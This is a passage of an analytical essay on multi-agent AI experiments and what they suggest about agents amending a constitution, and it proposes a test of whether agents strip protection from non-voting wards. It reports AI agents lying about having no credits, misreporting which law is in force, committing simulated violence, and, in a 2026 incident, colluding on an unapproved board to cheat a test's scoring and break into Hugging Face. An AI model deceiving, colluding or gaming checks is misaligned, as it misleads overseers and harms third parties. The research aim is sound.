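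The voters paid roughly what the law required, although there were no police. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the voters cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. Campaigners for higher taxes had the opposite effect. Altera ran each setting four times. In a control where the constitution stayed the same whatever the agents wanted, payments stayed constant too, so the campaigns worked by changing the law. In another control, Altera removed the parts of the agents' software that handled social awareness and goals, and payments rose under both kinds of campaign.

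In its sample instructions for an anti-tax campaigner, Altera wrote that 20% is "incredibly high" and that the rate should be about 5–10%, which is what the voters adopted. The experiment therefore shows that three scripted persuaders can get 25 other agents to change a rule within minutes and then obey the new one, but not that agents can work out a tax policy for themselves. A single agent drafted all the amendments, so its wording could have mattered as much as the votes. The voters were also cutting their own taxes, and no separate group lived on what was in the chest.

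### Five worlds with one constitution

Two years later, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reported a much longer experiment, which ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Violence, theft and arson were possible but illegal. All the towns started with the same five-article constitution, which agents could amend if 70% of them agreed.

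| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Articles added | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium | 15 | 7 |

The Grok town lost all its agents within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on them, and all eventually died. The Claude town was peaceful, passed laws constantly and kept its criminal law perfectly, but it had a serious problem with honesty. Its agents were the most likely to tell their neighbours falsely that they had no credits left. Akkil and colleagues checked these claims against the town's accounts.

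The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. This figure may overstate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer supported it, and there were fewer than six recorded votes per proposal on average, so the record may leave out agents who would have objected. The agents were also ten copies of one model with different job descriptions.

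Much of the towns' politics came from those job descriptions. One of the Claude town's first laws was an "Inaction Tax" that took credits from "stagnant" agents. The agent that proposed it had been instructed to push for taxes and penalties, and to make the economy "punish inaction". Under the original constitution, equality was already "not an inherent right" but something agents kept by contributing. Another agent was instructed to create conflict, including by physical confrontation. In the Grok town, it was the first to be punched, and it immediately hit back.

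*Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares constitutions that agents deliberate over with ones that evolve, also emphasizes contribution. In one of its games, an overseer eliminates the lowest contributor every ten turns. Humans living under a compact would probably be among the lowest contributors, so a society that adopted this principle would be dangerous for them.

Agents also behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. A Claude agent that had committed no crimes among other Claudes threatened a neighbour once and robbed it twice, after the neighbour had repeatedly burned down its home and the library. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. That is plausible, but the figures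 come from one representative run of each town, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The all-Grok town also collapsed so early that the two rates cover very different periods.

The agents were bad at making deals. In the Grok town alone they made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns, and one of the buyers got its money back. An agent in the mixed town announced that a new article was in force even though the voters had rejected it. A compact would need a public record of its current terms that no party could misreport.

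### Laws written as code

In GovSim, an earlier test, agents must limit their catch from a shared fishery to keep it from collapsing. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write their own fishing laws as computer code. Software checks each proposal before the agents vote, and the laws they pass run automatically. When there were enough fish, the proportion of communities in which all five agents survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government. Self-government gave no such advantage when fishing couldn't feed everyone.

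Good laws can stop agents from wasting a shared resource, but if there is only enough food for four of five agents, the agents must still decide who goes without. A protected group would most need its protection at that point. In the fishery, however, every agent at risk also had a vote, so the experiment did not test how agents treat a group without one.

Present tests of voting have another gap. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a constitution for economies of AI agents, notes that an earlier comparison of voting rules used only sincere voters. That comparison did not test strategic voting or hostile blocs. A party that copies itself to win a vote would be an extreme case of both.

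### Games with visible code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read an opponent's code before acting, the setting in which two FairBots cooperate, and tested them in pairs and in evolving populations (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*). Some models wrote cooperative programs, but others wrote programs that were deceptive or only maximized their own payoff. Publishing code therefore doesn't guarantee honest behaviour, even when the code is an ordinary program instead of a neural network.

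Language models can also help to check such programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves what happens in every pairing of eight small programs, including the wary and trusting types. People wrote some of the proofs, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote others. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verified them. Rival minds could work this way too, since they would need to trust only the checker, not the AI that found the proof. But these proofs cover short programs, not trained neural networks.

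### Agents that coordinated without permission

The largest case of coordination among AI agents happened during a test of hacking skills, not a planned experiment on cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, examined how they did it. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their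 cheats.

Shared training could explain some of this. Similar agents with similar tasks tend to have the same ideas, so hundreds of them might have tried to cheat without communicating. Imitation could explain more, because once one agent posts a method that works, others can copy it without promising anything. A compact needs a stronger kind of agreement, in which agents give something up because others have promised to do the same.

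Nearly sixty messages and files per agent is too much communication for shared training to be the only explanation. The agents cooperated, but they seem to have had the same aim, so they didn't have to bargain over which aim to pursue. Training also didn't force them all to act alike, since about 500 did not join the attack, and at least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by rerunning the test in a sealed environment. Some agents would have no board, some could read it but not post, and some could do both. Cheating without a board would point to shared training. More cheating among agents that could only read would point to imitation, and any further increase among agents that could also post would show the effect of two-way cooperation. The experimenters would also have to give the agents conflicting aims to find out whether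 they could keep a bargain.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which also controlled what they had to redact. Still, the incident is a warning that AIs assigned to check one another's promises to humans may work together even if they run on separate computers.

### What carries over to a compact

None of these experiments shows rival minds choosing to give up their independence. Copies of one model may play different characters, but they have the same training and usually similar values. The mixed town had models from four companies, but all its agents had the same general instruction to live, explore and thrive. Their rivalry was more like that between neighbours than between powers with incompatible goals for the whole future.

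The agents' training data also includes writing about politics. *Project Sid* acknowledges that models trained on human knowledge can't show how a democracy would first emerge, because that knowledge already includes democracy. If a model trained on Hobbes reproduces his theory, that is weak evidence that the theory applies to minds in general.

Few of the agents have anything lasting to lose. An agent that dies in Emergence World loses its place in a 15-day simulation, but the underlying model is unaffected and may not care. A party to a real compact might lose a galaxy, so it would have far more reason both to look for loopholes and to avoid a war.

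Some of the findings depend less on motives and could apply to any society with similar procedures. A small group can get a rule changed, someone can misreport the law, and a voting record can make a law look more widely supported than it is. The five towns also had very different outcomes, which counts against general predictions about what "AIs" would agree to. If the choice of model decides whether ten agents write 32 articles or all die within four days, a forecaster has to specify which minds the forecast covers.

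### A test for the erosion of a protective clause

*Artificial Leviathan*, *Project Sid* and *Emergence World* did not include a protected group outside the ruling society, so they could not test whether agents would amend such a group's protection. An experiment with present models could test this.

In one possible experiment, twelve AI agents, three from each of four companies, share 100 units of energy a day. Four outsiders, called wards, need two units each to survive, and they can't vote, work or fight. The constitution reserves ten units for the wards and divides the other 90 equally among the agents. If the agents abolished this reserve, each agent's income would rise by about 11%, from 7.5 units to 8.3. To make the agents real rivals, the experimenters could train each company's models to pursue a different project that uses energy, and let them keep their savings and memories between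 sessions.

The instructions should explain how to propose a law and vote, but not what to value. The clause should be one of a dozen, so that it doesn't stand out as the point of the test. Simple programs could play the wards, sending requests for energy and complaints when it doesn't arrive. In some runs, human volunteers could play the wards instead, which would show whether the agents could talk them into giving up their rights.

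The experimenters would compare three versions of the constitution. In the first, three quarters of the votes can change the clause. In the second, changing the clause requires the wards' consent, but three quarters of the votes can repeal that requirement. In the third, repealing the requirement also takes the wards' consent. They would run each version both with a fixed number of voters and with agents that could spend energy on copies of themselves, each with its own vote.

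The main measure should be the share of the wards' energy needs that is met, because the agents could keep the clause but redefine "ward" or stop supplying energy. The experimenters should also record who first proposed each change, what the agents said privately, and how long the protection lasted. Copies of the agents saved on the first day could judge later rulings to show whether the interpretation of the clause had drifted.

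Several controls would help to explain a loss of protection:

- **A frozen constitution.** If the wards still lose energy, the agents are breaking the rule instead of amending it.
- **A useless clause.** This reserves ten units for a lamp that nobody needs. If it disappears as quickly as the wards' clause, the agents are probably just cutting an expense. If the wards' clause lasts longer, they give the wards some weight.
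- **No clause.** This shows how much the agents would give the wards voluntarily.
- **No messages.** If agents that can't communicate vote the same way, shared training is a better explanation than persuasion.
- **Twelve copies of one model.** A comparison with the mixed group shows whether diversity protects the wards.
- **Different names.** The wards could be "humans", "AI agents" or "residents of Zone 3". Models trained to be kind to humans might protect only the first group.
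- **Useful wards.** Giving the wards a job that the agents need done would test the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that dependence protects people better than formal control.

The runs would have to be long. If the clause had a 1% chance of failing in each round of voting, it would fail in only 14% of runs that lasted fifteen rounds, but in 87% of runs that lasted two hundred. The experimenters should count each run as one observation, since agents in the same town influence one another. About 40 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 50%. If the clause survived all 40 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

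The agents might also behave well because they recognized that they were being tested. To check for this, the experimenters could present some runs as an ordinary job, such as allocating computing time among departments, and see whether the results changed. A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If models trained to help humans voted to let the wards starve in exchange for an 11% raise, there would be little reason to expect better from stronger minds with less friendly training. But even if the models kept the clause protecting the wards, more capable minds with more to gain might still remove it.
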